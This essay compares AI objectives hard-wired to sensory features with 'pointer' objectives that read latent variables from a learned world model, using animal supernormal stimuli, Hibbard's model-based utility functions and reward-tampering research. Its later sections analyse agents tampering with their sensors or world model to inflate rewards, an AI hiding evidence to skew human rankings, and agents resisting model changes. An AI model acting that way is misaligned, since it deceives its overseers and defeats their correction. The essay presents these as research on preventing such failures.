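# Goals as pointers into a learned world model versus directly encoded value features

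## Two places an objective can get its input

In artificial intelligence and the study of animal behaviour, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes and avoid others. Its objective is the standard it uses to rank those outcomes. To apply that standard, the agent needs information about the world, which can come either straight from its senses, through a fixed detector for a colour, a taste or a smile, or from what it has worked out about the world, such as its estimate of whether a person is well. The choice matters most for agents that go on learning, because their estimates change while a fixed detector stays the same.

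Suppose a company builds a household robot to make its owner happy. The owner's happiness is the *target*, which is what the designer, or the process that built the agent, meant the agent to pursue. No camera records happiness directly, so the engineers must connect the robot's objective to it some other way. One team installs a smile detector on the camera feed and has the robot treat a high reading as good. The detector is a *value feature*, a fixed function of the agent's input whose output the agent treats as good or bad. An objective built from value features that stay the same while the world model learns is a *hard-wired objective*.

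A rival team starts from the robot's *world model*, the part of an agent that predicts what it will observe and what its actions will cause. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term applied to video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. Zhu adopts a broad definition that includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Prediction is what matters for an objective, because a planning agent has to foresee the results of its actions.

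Most of what a good world model contains is *latent variables*, quantities the agent infers and does not observe directly. The essay *The Pointers Problem* gives trees, rocks and cars as examples, since eyes receive light and the viewer infers the tree from it. The robot's model might include the variable "this person is happy", which the robot infers from her face, her voice, how she slept and what she said at breakfast. If the rival team has the objective read that variable, the robot has a *pointer objective*, whose evaluations change when the model's estimates change. The *binding* is the link that determines which latent variable the objective reads.

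A smile is only a *proxy* for happiness, meaning that it accompanies happiness in familiar conditions but can fail to do so in new ones. Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, filmed 163 people as they recounted episodes of 22 positive emotions, and found smiling to be a distinctive feature of only eight. Interest was associated with a turn of the head, and determination with a raised chin. The detector also errs in the other direction, because people smile when they are embarrassed or sad, or when manners require it, according to *No smile like another*. *Smiling in Pain* reports that the muscle movement that produces a smile is among the most common seemingly incongruent expressions of people in pain.

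### The two designs as formulas

The hard-wired objective is

U(o) = w · f(o) = w₁f₁(o) + w₂f₂(o) + …

Here o is the agent's observations, such as a video frame. The function f turns them into a list of numbers, one per value feature. Each weight in w sets how much its feature counts and whether it counts for or against. Neither f nor w changes when the world model learns.

Working systems use objectives of this kind. Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, recorded the faces of five people driving through a simulated maze, and trained a network on about 64,000 frames to predict from the view of the maze how likely the driver was to be smiling. They then added the network's output, with a weight of 6, to the scores a simulated vehicle used to choose its steering angle. The vehicle drove for about 80 seconds on average before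 a collision, compared with 53 seconds without the smile term, and covered more ground. The team called smiles an "approximate measure" of positive emotion, and an approximate measure was enough for their purpose.

An agent with a hard-wired objective may still have an excellent world model. It can predict the observations that each action would bring and apply f to those predictions. Learning then improves its forecasts of smiles but does not change the score of a given smile.

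The pointer objective is

U(h) = E[u(z) | h, M] = Σ P(z | h, M) · u(z), summed over the possible values of z

The history h is the record of everything the agent has observed and done so far, M is its world model, and z is the latent variable that the binding picks out. P(z | h, M) is the probability that the model gives to each value of z in the light of the history, and u(z) is how good that value would be. E stands for expectation, the average of u(z) weighted by those probabilities. When z has only two values, the formula shrinks to

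U(h) = P(happy | h, M) · u(happy) + P(not happy | h, M) · u(not happy)

Suppose the owner has just had bad news and is smiling politely at a visitor. The detector returns 0.9, so the hard-wired objective, with a weight of 10, scores the scene 9. A world model that includes the news might assign a probability of 0.2 to her being happy. With u(happy) = 10 and u(not happy) = 0, the pointer objective scores the same scene 2.

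Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed essentially this formula, with z ranging over histories of the model's internal states, and illustrated it with his dogs. They were out of his sight as he wrote. He was confident that they were in the kitchen, inferred from the silence that they were resting, and judged them reasonably happy, all from his mental model and with no dog in view. The formula also has a textbook relative in the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard mathematics of acting without seeing the whole state of the world. There, as *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) sets out, the reward for an action under a belief is the expectation of its reward over the hidden states:

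ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) · r(s, a), summed over the hidden states s

where b(s) is the probability that the agent's belief gives to state s, and r(s, a) the reward for action a in that state. The textbook designer knows the list of hidden states in advance. Hibbard's designer does not, because the agent has yet to learn its model, and so must write the objective before the variable it should read exists. Hibbard's answer to the problem of binding was to equip the agent with specifications, such as descriptions, images or sounds, for it to match against structures in the learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

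The expectation appears in the formula only because the agent cannot observe z. The function u assigns value to the owner's happiness, and a high estimate of it has no value of its own. *The Pointers Problem* makes the same point about people, who want others to be happy and not just to look happy to them.

### Fixed copies and live references

People often conflate two distinctions between objectives. The first is whether an objective is about low-level matters, close to the raw input, or high-level ones such as health and happiness. The second is whether it holds its own fixed copy of a concept or refers to the version that the world model currently uses. All four combinations are possible.

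| Content | Fixed copy | Live reference |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level | A detector for raised lip corners in the camera image | The model's current estimate that the owner's lip corners are raised, even when her back is to the camera |
| High-level | A network that learned to recognise happiness, then frozen into the objective | The model's current estimate that the owner is happy |

The frozen network is the case that causes confusion. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested that we train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then "hard-wire the result of this learning" as the innate values of more intelligent machines. Happiness is a high-level concept, but the frozen recogniser is still a fixed copy, so by the definitions above it is a value feature, however many layers it has.

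Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, objected to the proposal on other grounds. Suppose a recogniser is trained on pictures with smiles labelled positive and frowns, cats and boats labelled negative. A concept of "smile" that excludes microscopic smiley faces fits those labels, and so does one that includes them, so the labels alone cannot determine which a learner will acquire. Hibbard had replied that such an intelligent machine would have recognisers better than any human's, which no tiny smiley face would fool. The two disagreed about how accurate the copy would be when it was frozen. Even if it were as accurate as Hibbard claimed, whatever the machine later discovered about happiness would not reach its objective. A live reference would let those discoveries reach the objective, but it would not answer Yudkowsky's argument, because someone would still have to choose which variable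 it binds to, and "happy" and "smiling" may fit the same labelled examples equally well. Hibbard himself moved towards live reference in a later proposal, recounted in the 2011 paper, under which machines would "constantly relearn" to recognise humans and their emotions.

The word "pointer" comes from programming, where it means a stored address. A program that follows the address gets the value currently stored there, whereas a copy keeps the value from when it was made. In a pointer objective, the address leads to a latent variable. *The Pointers Problem* is named for a separate question, which is whether that latent variable corresponds to anything in the world. Its example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. That person's objective may be correctly bound to a latent variable for the ghosts' happiness, even though ghosts don't exist.

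### A test for pointing

A sceptic may object that "points to" is too vague to distinguish the two kinds of objective. Suppose an agent's program is ten billion bits long, and flipping a particular hundred of them would leave the agent just as capable but make it pursue something quite different. Those hundred bits might spell out an objective in full, or they might be an address into the world model. They shape behaviour in both cases, so if shaping behaviour is enough to count as pointing, every objective is a pointer.

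The sceptic is right that flipping the hundred bits settles nothing. Both designs contain parameters of that sort: the weights w in one, the binding in the other. A more informative experiment leaves the objective's own parameters alone and changes the world model's estimate of z. If the evaluation follows the estimate, the objective reads z. If the evaluation stays put, the objective has its input from somewhere else. (Work on learned optimisation has since 2019 spoken of modelling an objective as against internalising it, which is a closely related division.)

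The experimenter must also hold the observations fixed, including the predicted ones. Otherwise a robot with a smile detector could appear to pass. If the experimenter raises its model's estimate that the owner is happy, the model will predict more smiles. The robot's expected score for spending the evening with her will then rise, but only through f. With the images held constant, changing the estimate can alter a pointer objective's score but not the smile detector's.

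Interventions of this kind are feasible in artificial networks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes one on Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that they could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. They then altered that activity to flip a square from "yours" to "mine", and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The experiment concerned predictions rather than values, but the same logic applies to the input of an objective. Being able to read a variable from a system's internal activity does not show that its objective uses that variable. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four properties that an internal state may have: it carries information, the information is useful for the agent's goals, it is in a usable format, and the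 system actually uses it. A robot's world model could contain a perfectly accurate estimate of its owner's happiness, in a usable format, while the robot's objective still took only the number of smiles as input.

The test is better at confirming a pointer than at ruling one out. Networks often have redundant parts, so an objective might read two stored versions of z and barely respond when the experimenter alters only one. One internal state can also carry several contents, so an intervention on "happy" may also disturb "smiling". *Representation in large language models* credits Harding with the partial remedy of checking, after the intervention, that the other variable is still readable and unchanged.

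Another sign of a pointer objective is that it can be wrong about something. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists the possibility of misrepresentation among its criteria for saying that a state represents a property, along with carrying information about the property and being in use. The robot's estimate that its owner is happy can be mistaken, and later evidence can correct both the estimate and the evaluation based on it. Later evidence doesn't change the smile detector's score, which depends only on the image.

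### Tracking, and three ways a world model improves

*Tracking* is how closely the agent's ranking of outcomes agrees with the target's ranking as the world model improves. A simple measure of agreement at a given moment is the share of pairs of outcomes that both rankings put in the same order. Take three evenings, listed from best to worst by the target's ranking: the owner is happy and beaming, she is quietly content with a book, or she is in pain and smiling for a guest's sake. A smile detector ranks the painful evening above the quiet one, so it agrees with the target on two of the three pairs. Tracking depends on whether that share rises, falls or stays the same as the agent learns more.

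There is some reason to expect learning to go far in capable agents. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can reach a wide range of goals, each made up of as many as n steps in sequence, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. They proved that anyone with access to such an agent's choices can recover from them the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

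√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an outcome has a 50% chance and the agent always acts optimally, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.1 for 51-step goals and at most 0.01 for 5,001-step goals. Longer plans and fewer failures require a more accurate model. The estimate comes from giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, with no latent variables, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it. Both theorems concern what an agent's behaviour reveals about its environment. They don't establish whether its objective takes any of that information as input.

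A world model can improve in three ways, and they bear differently on the two designs.

- **Better estimates.** The variables stay the same and the probabilities get closer to the truth, as when the robot learns that a tight jaw under a smile usually means pain. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, note that the standard rule for updating probabilities covers exactly this situation, in which the agent learns that a proposition it had already entertained is true. Better estimates feed directly into a pointer objective. They reach a hard-wired one only through forecasts of what the agent will observe.
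- **Knowledge of more options.** The agent discovers things it could do, or results it could get, that were missing from its earlier plans. Karni and Vierø, in *Reverse Bayesianism*, distinguish new acts and new consequences, which enlarge the decision-maker's universe, from new links between acts and consequences already known. The robot might find out that a phone call to the owner's sister cheers her up, or that a photograph of a grinning face held up to the camera sets off the smile detector. Each discovery adds outcomes to the ranking, and a proxy that served well among the old outcomes may rank the new ones badly.
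- **Changed concepts.** A *concept change* splits, merges, moves or drops latent variables, beyond estimating them better. The robot's single variable "happy" might give way to two, one for passing pleasure and one for satisfaction with life, and the binding then has no obvious place to attach. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal concerns the movement of atoms and whose new physics has no clearly defined atoms in it. The agent then needs some way to translate its values from the old model into the new. An objective defined on sensory input avoids the difficulty, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe, though de Blanc thought the price too high: a signal of that sort is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders care about.

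## Objectives hard-wired to features of the input

Learning does not change what a hard-wired objective rewards, but it makes the agent better at getting that reward. Suppose a household robot is rewarded whenever its detector registers a smile. After a year, it has learned which jokes make its owner smile and when to tell them, but it still gets the same reward for a pained smile as for a happy one.

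Many animals are born with detectors of this kind. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) reviewed experiments in which animals responded to a few features of a scene, called sign stimuli, and ignored others they could sense. Robins defending a territory attacked a bare tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Male sticklebacks, small fish whose bellies turn red in the breeding season, attacked crude models with red undersides much more fiercely than realistic ones without red. A male raised alone reacted to the models the same way, so it could not have learned the feature from other fish.

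A reflex of this sort is not quite an objective, because the detector may trigger an action without any comparison of outcomes. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish organisms that merely carry out heuristics selected by evolution from those, such as humans, that also search for ways to reach their goals. Experiments on newly hatched animals are therefore good evidence of how fixed detectors fail when the surroundings change, but weaker evidence about planning agents, which can seek out things that trigger their detectors.

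### Gulls, beetles and turtles

A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. The spot is the feature, and the target is usually taken to be a meal from the parent. Tinbergen mentions that chicks also peck at cherries and the red rubber soles of shoes. In 1950 he and A. C. Perdeck reported that a thin red rod with three white rings near its tip drew more pecks than a model of a gull's head. Biologists call an object that provokes a stronger response than the natural one a *supernormal stimulus*. Here the experimenters separated the feature from the target by making an object that drew pecks but provided no food.

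Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the effect statistically, but Ross-Smith (2009) did so in a closely related species, in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. She took 31 chicks that had hatched in an incubator about a day earlier and showed each one the rod and two card models of a gull's head, one in profile and one seen from below. In 30 seconds, the rod drew an average of 21.7 pecks, the profile 17.1 and the view from below 16.2. The view from below tested Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation that a chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's spot from underneath, as a long thin red mark. If they were right, this model should have drawn more pecks than the profile, but it did not.

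In another experiment, Ross-Smith gave an ordinary model head one property of the rod at a time. The plain head drew 10.4 pecks. White stripes added 6.7, red colouring 3.5, extra length 0.6 and thinness 0.1. Together these additions come to about 10.9, and the rod, which has all four properties, beat the plain head by 10.5. This nearly matches the weighted sum w · f(o), in which each feature contributes its own amount whether or not the whole looks like a gull. But the sum held only over part of the range. When Ross-Smith started from heads with most of the rod's properties and left one out, pecking rates stayed higher than addition would predict. The small contributions of length and thinness fit an older result in Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, which found that a long, thin bill did not draw more pecks than a standard one.

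The chick's detector is set at hatching but can change afterwards, which complicates the textbook version of the story. Tinbergen's original counts also favoured a black spot over a red one, and he later adjusted them because he had shown the red model more often than the rest. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) repeated the experiment with replicas of his models. The red spot drew fewer pecks than the black one when the red model was shown more often, and more pecks when all the models were shown equally often. Tinbergen had therefore guessed correctly, and repeated exposure does weaken the response. Ross-Smith also found that among chicks taken from nests, the heavier and presumably older ones pecked more at realistic heads and less at flat ones.

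It is also unclear what the rod represents to the chick. Ross-Smith points out that worms, insect larvae and small fish can be long, reddish and ringed. She also notes that chicks in an earlier study called to model heads but were nearly silent while pecking at rods. The rod may trigger a prey detector, or the response may be an accident of the chick's nervous system. Her experiments could not rule out the second possibility.

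The jewel beetle's target is easier to identify. Males of this Australian species fly in search of females, which stay on the ground. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, noticed males trying to mate with discarded stubbies, which are squat brown beer bottles. They laid four on open ground, where two attracted beetles within 30 minutes and six males mounted the bottles in total. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), the males stayed until the researchers removed them, and one held on while ants bit its genitals. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the glass together with the light reflected by its small bumps, which resembles the reflection from the female's pitted back. A wine bottle of a different brown attracted no beetles, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize Winner*. The males clearly pursued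 the wrong object, but the feature that attracted them remains a reasonable guess, because the study involved only a handful of beetles and bottles and did not vary colour and texture separately.

There is much more evidence on sea turtles. Hatchlings emerge on the beach, mostly at night, and must reach the water before predators or dehydration kill them. The Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission's *Artificial Lighting* describes an inborn tendency to move in the brightest direction and away from dark silhouettes. On a natural beach, the brightest direction is usually the open sky above the sea. Where there is electric lighting behind the beach, brightness, the feature hatchlings follow, no longer reliably indicates the sea, which is their target.

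McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026), in *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, analysed surveys of a heavily lit stretch of the Florida coast from 2018 to 2023. Hatchlings emerged from 1,048 nests, and at 377 of them (36%) at least five hatchlings crawled the wrong way. At those nests, an average of 54% of the hatchlings were disoriented, and only 39% of the disoriented hatchlings reached the water. Disorientation affected more nests on darker nights, probably because moonlight reduces the contrast between lamps and the horizon. Surveys of tracks cannot isolate the effect of lamps, but Thums, Whiting and colleagues (2016), in *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit*, isolated it for hatchlings swimming away from shore. They fitted 40 green turtle hatchlings with transmitters and released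 half of them while a lamp shone from a moored boat. With the lamp on, 88% of the tracks headed towards it, and the hatchlings spent 23% longer in the shallows, where predators are most dangerous.

### When proxies come apart from their targets

Cases like these are *evolutionary traps*, which Robertson and Blumstein (2019) define as maladaptive behaviour resulting from rapid ecological change. When the behaviour is a choice of where to live or breed, biologists call it an ecological trap. National Geographic (2013), reporting on a review, called traps surprisingly common where animals come into contact with humans, giving the example of a Cuban tree frog trying to eat a Christmas light. Nobody has a good estimate of the overall rate, because biologists are more likely to notice and publish a cue's failure, such as a beetle on a bottle, than a cue that keeps working. Researchers know more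 about the conditions under which traps arise.

One condition is that something new resembles the old cue. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* notes that resemblance can help, as when prey flee an unfamiliar predator that looks like a familiar one. It does harm when floating plastic looks like food. The new thing can even provide a stronger cue than the original. According to *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, some roads and buildings polarise light more strongly than streams do, and water insects lay their eggs on them, where the eggs die.

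Traps can also arise without a lookalike, when the same cue arrives at the wrong time. Lake sturgeon time their spawning by water temperature and the phase of the moon, and *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* links shifts in those cues under climate change to lower survival among the young. Traps may be more dangerous when the cue remains but the target deteriorates. In the mathematical model of *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, degrading a habitat that animals already prefer is more likely to drive them extinct than adding a new, misleading one.

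A little arithmetic shows how much error a detector can tolerate. Let p be the share of an animal's responses that reach the real target. Each of those brings a benefit B, and each of the others costs C. The average gain per response is

pB − (1 − p)C

which is positive as long as p > C / (B + C). If mating is worth 10 and an hour wasted on a bottle costs 1, a male beetle does better to respond than to abstain until more than ten in every eleven of his attempts are with bottles. If a false response costs as much as a true one gains, the limit is one in two. A supernormal stimulus lowers p by drawing responses away from the real thing. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, reached a compatible result with a much richer model of linked populations: traps did most damage when they were widespread, costly and highly attractive.

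How long a trap lasts depends on where the preference comes from. *Trapped by habitat choice* argues that traps can be very stable when the preference is genetically fixed. They are less stable when animals learn to prefer the habitat they grew up in, because a few individuals end up in the better habitat by mistake and their offspring then prefer it. An animal that chooses a habitat by how well it does there should not fall into a trap unless it misjudges its performance. This ordering favours objectives that learning can change, but only if the animal gets a chance to learn. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps allow only one response in a lifetime. A hatchling that dies in a car park, for example, cannot learn from its mistake.

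### What fixed detectors have in their favour

Evolution has equipped animals with many fixed detectors. Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a training process that selects for reproductive success. An animal that pursued reproductive success directly would have to work out how every meal and every injury affects it. To see why touching a hot stove is bad, for example, an infant would need to know that burns can become infected, that infections can kill and that dying would prevent it from having descendants. Pain makes this inference unnecessary, because natural selection over many generations has already linked burns to pain. Pain is also much easier to specify as an objective, because it reaches the brain as a signal and the frequency of one's genes in the population does not.

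The drawback of computing the answer beforehand is that it reflects the conditions of the time. Hubinger and colleagues mention people who decide not to have children. Such people may do very well by their own objectives and very badly by evolution's standard. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison with evolution only as an analogy, but hard-wiring saves computation whether or not the analogy holds. For example, a designer who wants a robot to avoid stairs can install a detector for sharp drops, so the robot doesn't have to reason about gravity and repair costs.

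Fixed detectors also work from the start. Ross-Smith's chicks were a day old and had never met a parent, and a turtle that had to learn a model of the coast before it could value the sea would die on the beach. An objective defined on a latent variable can't work until the agent has learned that variable. The definition of a value feature also stays the same however the agent's concepts later change, which is the advantage that de Blanc conceded to objectives defined on sensory input.

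A hard-wired objective also has a practical advantage, because once people know which feature it depends on, they can often fix errors by changing the surroundings rather than the animal. Turtle hatchlings head for light with wavelengths below about 560 nanometres, so Florida recommends shielded, downward-facing lamps with longer wavelengths, such as amber or red. Amber lamps can still mislead hatchlings, though, and McNally and colleagues report that few owners have adopted the recommended lighting.

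Hard-wired objectives depend on a stable causal link between the proxy and the target. Correlation is enough to predict one from the other, but when an agent acts to increase the proxy, the means available to it must also bring about the target. Tissue damage causes pain through the body's nerves, so avoiding pain usually means avoiding damage, whether on the savannah or in a city. The link between brightness and the sea depends on the landscape, which anyone with a lamp can alter. Links inside the body are more stable, though an agent that learns enough can interfere with them too, as people do with painkillers.

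Past success does not show that the link is causal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door happens to be red. The objectives of reaching doors and reaching red things earn identical scores there, and lead to different behavior only when the agent meets a blue door or a red object that is not a door.

### Utility functions and goal-models

In *On Goal-Models*, AI researcher Richard Ngo draws a related contrast between utility functions and goal-models. A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, usually in examples based on fairly simple features, such as how much of each good a person consumes. A goal-model is the same type of thing as a world model, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Someone building a great cathedral has an ideal of how its parts should fit together that no list of simple features captures.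 Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A goal-model guides the builder well when the work is close to the ideal, but it may not provide a meaningful way to judge how far some other cathedral falls short or to choose between two gambles on cathedrals.

Hard-wired objectives fit the description of utility functions. They score every case, but the scores can be wrong. The smile detector scores any image, whatever the robot has come to believe, and it is so shallow that a grimace can pass for a smile. The beetle's detector is just as global, which is why it responds to a bottle.

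But an objective's depth is separate from whether learning can affect it. Another of Ngo's examples of a simple feature is the welfare of individuals, which no sensor detects. An objective that depended on it would be shallow in Ngo's sense, but it would still be a pointer objective because the agent would have to infer welfare. Conversely, a goal-model could be a fixed copy. An architect may keep the same ideal for forty years while she learns more about stone, light and worshippers, and nothing she learns need alter the ideal.

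Goal-models also fit poorly with a measure of tracking that counts how many pairs of outcomes the agent ranks correctly, because a goal-model may not rank two outcomes that are both far from the ideal.

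## Objectives that read from a learned world model

A pointer objective can tell a pained smile from a happy one only if the robot's world model can. The model also has to form a variable for the owner's happiness, something has to pick that variable out from thousands of others, and the objective has to use it as input and stay connected to it as the model keeps learning.

### Whether the variable forms

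A learner has reason to keep a distinction only if it helps with the task being learned. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* gives the example of an AI learning to drive. It can discard information about planes in the sky, but it has to keep the link between heavy clouds and rain, because rain affects visibility and grip. Likewise, a household robot that learns only to fetch and clean might do both very well without ever forming a variable for happiness.

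Learning to predict everything the robot observes would help somewhat. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on a task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. Happiness mostly meets this condition because happy people talk, eat and sleep differently, but a sorrow that someone will never show does not.

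General competence does not guarantee a convenient variable either. Richens and colleagues proved that capable agents have an accurate world model, but such a model could predict changes of state correctly even if its information about happiness were spread across many variables.

A world model can also represent a variable too coarsely for an objective to use. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) studied planners for simulated robot arms. These planners receive a picture of the desired scene and pick the actions whose predicted latent state is closest to the picture's latent state. In a cube-stacking task, an attempt succeeded only if the hand ended within 2 centimetres of its goal position. When they used linear regression to read the hand's position from the latent state, the median error was 3.2 centimetres, so an objective that depends on that state cannot reliably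 distinguish a success from a near miss.

They then made the hand's position an explicit training target, and the error fell to 0.14 centimetres, but the success rate did not improve from about 30%. It rose by five percentage points only when they made the positions of both the hand and the cube targets. The planner compares whole latent states, so a variable can be easy to read from them and still have little effect on the comparison. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) notes another weakness of such objectives: a small distance to the goal helps only if it marks progress the agent can actually make.

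### Hibbard's agent

Hibbard's agent matches a description against its learned model, and he assumed that the variable described would form in that model. The agent first learns the model under a temporary objective that rewards learning, then switches to a permanent objective that contains the description.

He illustrated this with a world of three true-or-false variables, which change at every step:

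s(t) = r(t−1) xor v(t−1), with probability 0.99; otherwise the opposite

r(t) = s(t−1)

v(t) = r(t−1)

Here "xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent has one sensor for s and one for v, but none for r. It also has a switch that disconnects both sensors from the world and lets the agent write its own readings. The switch is a small version of the "delusion box" that Ring and Orseau used to argue that agents maximising an observed reward would choose to deceive themselves. At each step the agent guesses the value of r and scores 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise.

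The agent can discover that such a variable exists. Apart from the occasional random flip, the two sensors run through a cycle of seven pairs of readings. The pair (true, false) occurs twice in the cycle, followed once by (false, false) and once by (true, true), so the current readings don't determine the next ones. If the agent disconnects the sensors for a few steps and reconnects them, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached had they stayed connected. Something outside the sensors must therefore store the position in the cycle. The simplest model that fits has three environment variables, and the description matches the variable that has no sensor. Hibbard used a program to check 1,458 candidate models of the same length, and only the true rules, written in two equivalent ways, reproduced the cycle.

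Once the objective is bound to r, its formula is

U(h) = P(r is true | h, M) if the agent guesses "true", and P(r is false | h, M) if it guesses "false"

Hibbard's Proposition 3 is that this agent will never use the switch to manipulate its observations. Without any information, both probabilities are 0.5 and so is the expected score. With working sensors the agent can do much better, because r always equals the previous value of s, which it has just seen. If it disconnects the sensors, it has to extrapolate, and each step adds a 1% chance of a flip it cannot see. Under the rules above, its guess would be right 99% of the time on the second step after the last accurate reading, and about 66% of the time on the hundredth. Writing false readings gains it nothing, because the objective uses the readings only as evidence about r. By contrast, an agent rewarded whenever the first sensor read "true"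 would immediately disconnect it and write "true" at every step.

The result also holds when the objective concerns a variable that, unlike r, the agent can observe directly. In Hibbard's other example, which has such a variable, the agent averages 0.875 if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it doesn't.

This depends on the world being somewhat unpredictable. If the 0.99 were 1, an agent with an accurate model could calculate r forever with its sensors disconnected. It would have no reason to deceive itself, but it would also have no reason to keep observing the world. Hibbard also acknowledged that two examples do not prove the point for a broad class of agents.

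Hibbard's main caveat is that the description might not match exactly one variable. If the world contained two variables without sensors, "the one that neither sensor shows" would be ambiguous, and if it contained none, the agent would have nothing to pursue. He expected the designers of real agents to know enough about the world to avoid this, and suggested objectives such as keeping a particular person, John Smith, healthy. He also assumed that algorithms would exist to do the matching. In the toy world he could choose a description with exactly one match, but outside it this is a large assumption. A description of happiness, for example, would have to match "happy" and exclude "smiling", "says she is happy" and "happy when I'm in the room".

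### The true value and the estimate

Hibbard's agent never sees r, so one might ask whether it is pursuing a correct guess or only a confident one. In his example the two come to the same thing. Suppose that the agent's model stays fixed and takes into account everything the agent has done. Then, for any given plan, the estimate it expects to hold later is on average the estimate it would make now:

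E[ E[u(z) | h′, M] | h, M ] = E[u(z) | h, M]

where h is the history so far, with the plan taken as given, and h′ the longer history after carrying it out. An agent that remembers disconnecting its sensors cannot expect to become more confident by doing so.

The equation fails if a plan can change the model. Suppose the robot puts the probability that its owner is happy at 0.2, and values her happiness at 10. Calling her sister would raise the probability to 0.6, but the robot could also overwrite part of its model so that it returned 0.99 regardless of the evidence.

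| Plan | Score for her happiness, by the current model | Score for the robot's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Call her sister | 6 | 6 |
| Overwrite the model | 2 | 9.9 |

An objective over the later estimate ranks the second plan higher. It has the same fault as the smile detector, because the agent can score well just by raising a reading, in this case an internal one rather than a camera image. The agent can never score plans by the true value directly, but it can judge every predicted future with its current model, and according to that model, overwriting does nothing for the owner.

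*The Pointers Problem* shows how the same fault arises when the estimate belongs to someone else. An AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If one world contains a genocide in an obscure country and the pictures leave it out, the person ranks that world as highly as one without it. If the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, the person ranks it low, and the AI may learn only to keep killings out of the news. The AI controls the evidence from which the person forms the estimate, so it can mislead them without tampering with their mind. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would not solve the problem, since people cannot foresee all the effects of an action and may lack the concepts to understand some actions, as a premodern thinker would with genetic engineering.

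The essay also answers the worry that nobody can pursue what they cannot estimate. People care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet or think about. A planner only needs to estimate how its own choices would change those strangers' happiness, not how happy they all are. Most choices wouldn't change their happiness at all.

### Keeping the link while the model learns

The equation above held the model fixed, but a useful agent keeps learning. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analyses Hibbard's idea as "belief-based rewards". The agent represents its belief as a list of numbers, and a fixed function converts the list into a reward. The model might at first represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), then after further training represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward function would then encourage the opposite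 behaviour, even though neither the world nor the agent's belief had changed.

An agent that foresees such a reversal, and wants its future self to pursue its present objective, has a reason to stop its model from changing. It could also keep the objective by updating the reward function whenever the model changes. The analysis includes a third design, in which the agent plans as if it will always use its current model. This agent has no incentive to interfere with later changes to the model, but for the same reason it has no incentive to protect the link, so its designers have to maintain it.

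The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly at all times. Otherwise the agent may seek out situations in which its belief is accurate but the reward function misreads it as success. In a small test world, an agent earns rewards for diamonds in a goal area and can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens. According to the analysis, belief-based rewards can solve this case. The agent sees the real diamonds first and can later clear the lens, so keeping track of where the real ones are helps its model predict what it will see.

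An agent's beliefs contain only information that was already in its past observations and actions, so in principle a fixed function of the whole history could reward exactly the same behaviour. But to work out from raw history whether the diamonds are real, that function would have to reproduce much of what the world model already computes. A pointer saves the designer from building that machinery twice. Hibbard expected the match between description and variable to change from time to time in people and in agents that learn throughout their lives. The harder case, in which the old variable has no clear successor, is a problem of concept change.

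### Values for abstract ideas

In Hibbard's proposal, the designer writes a description by hand. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, training can instead link the objective to the world model. *My AGI Threat Model* describes an agent whose programmers write a reward function, which might take input from a button or a camera. The agent also learns a separate value function, which takes the latent variables of its world model as input, and uses it to evaluate plans. An idea such as "differentiate both sides of the equation" can therefore acquire value, even though no sensor detects it. Dreamer, an existing system, learns a value function from sequences of events that its world model generates.

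The essay assumes some version of temporal-difference learning, whose basic rule is

V(zₜ) ← V(zₜ) + η [ Rₜ + γ V(zₜ₊₁) − V(zₜ) ]

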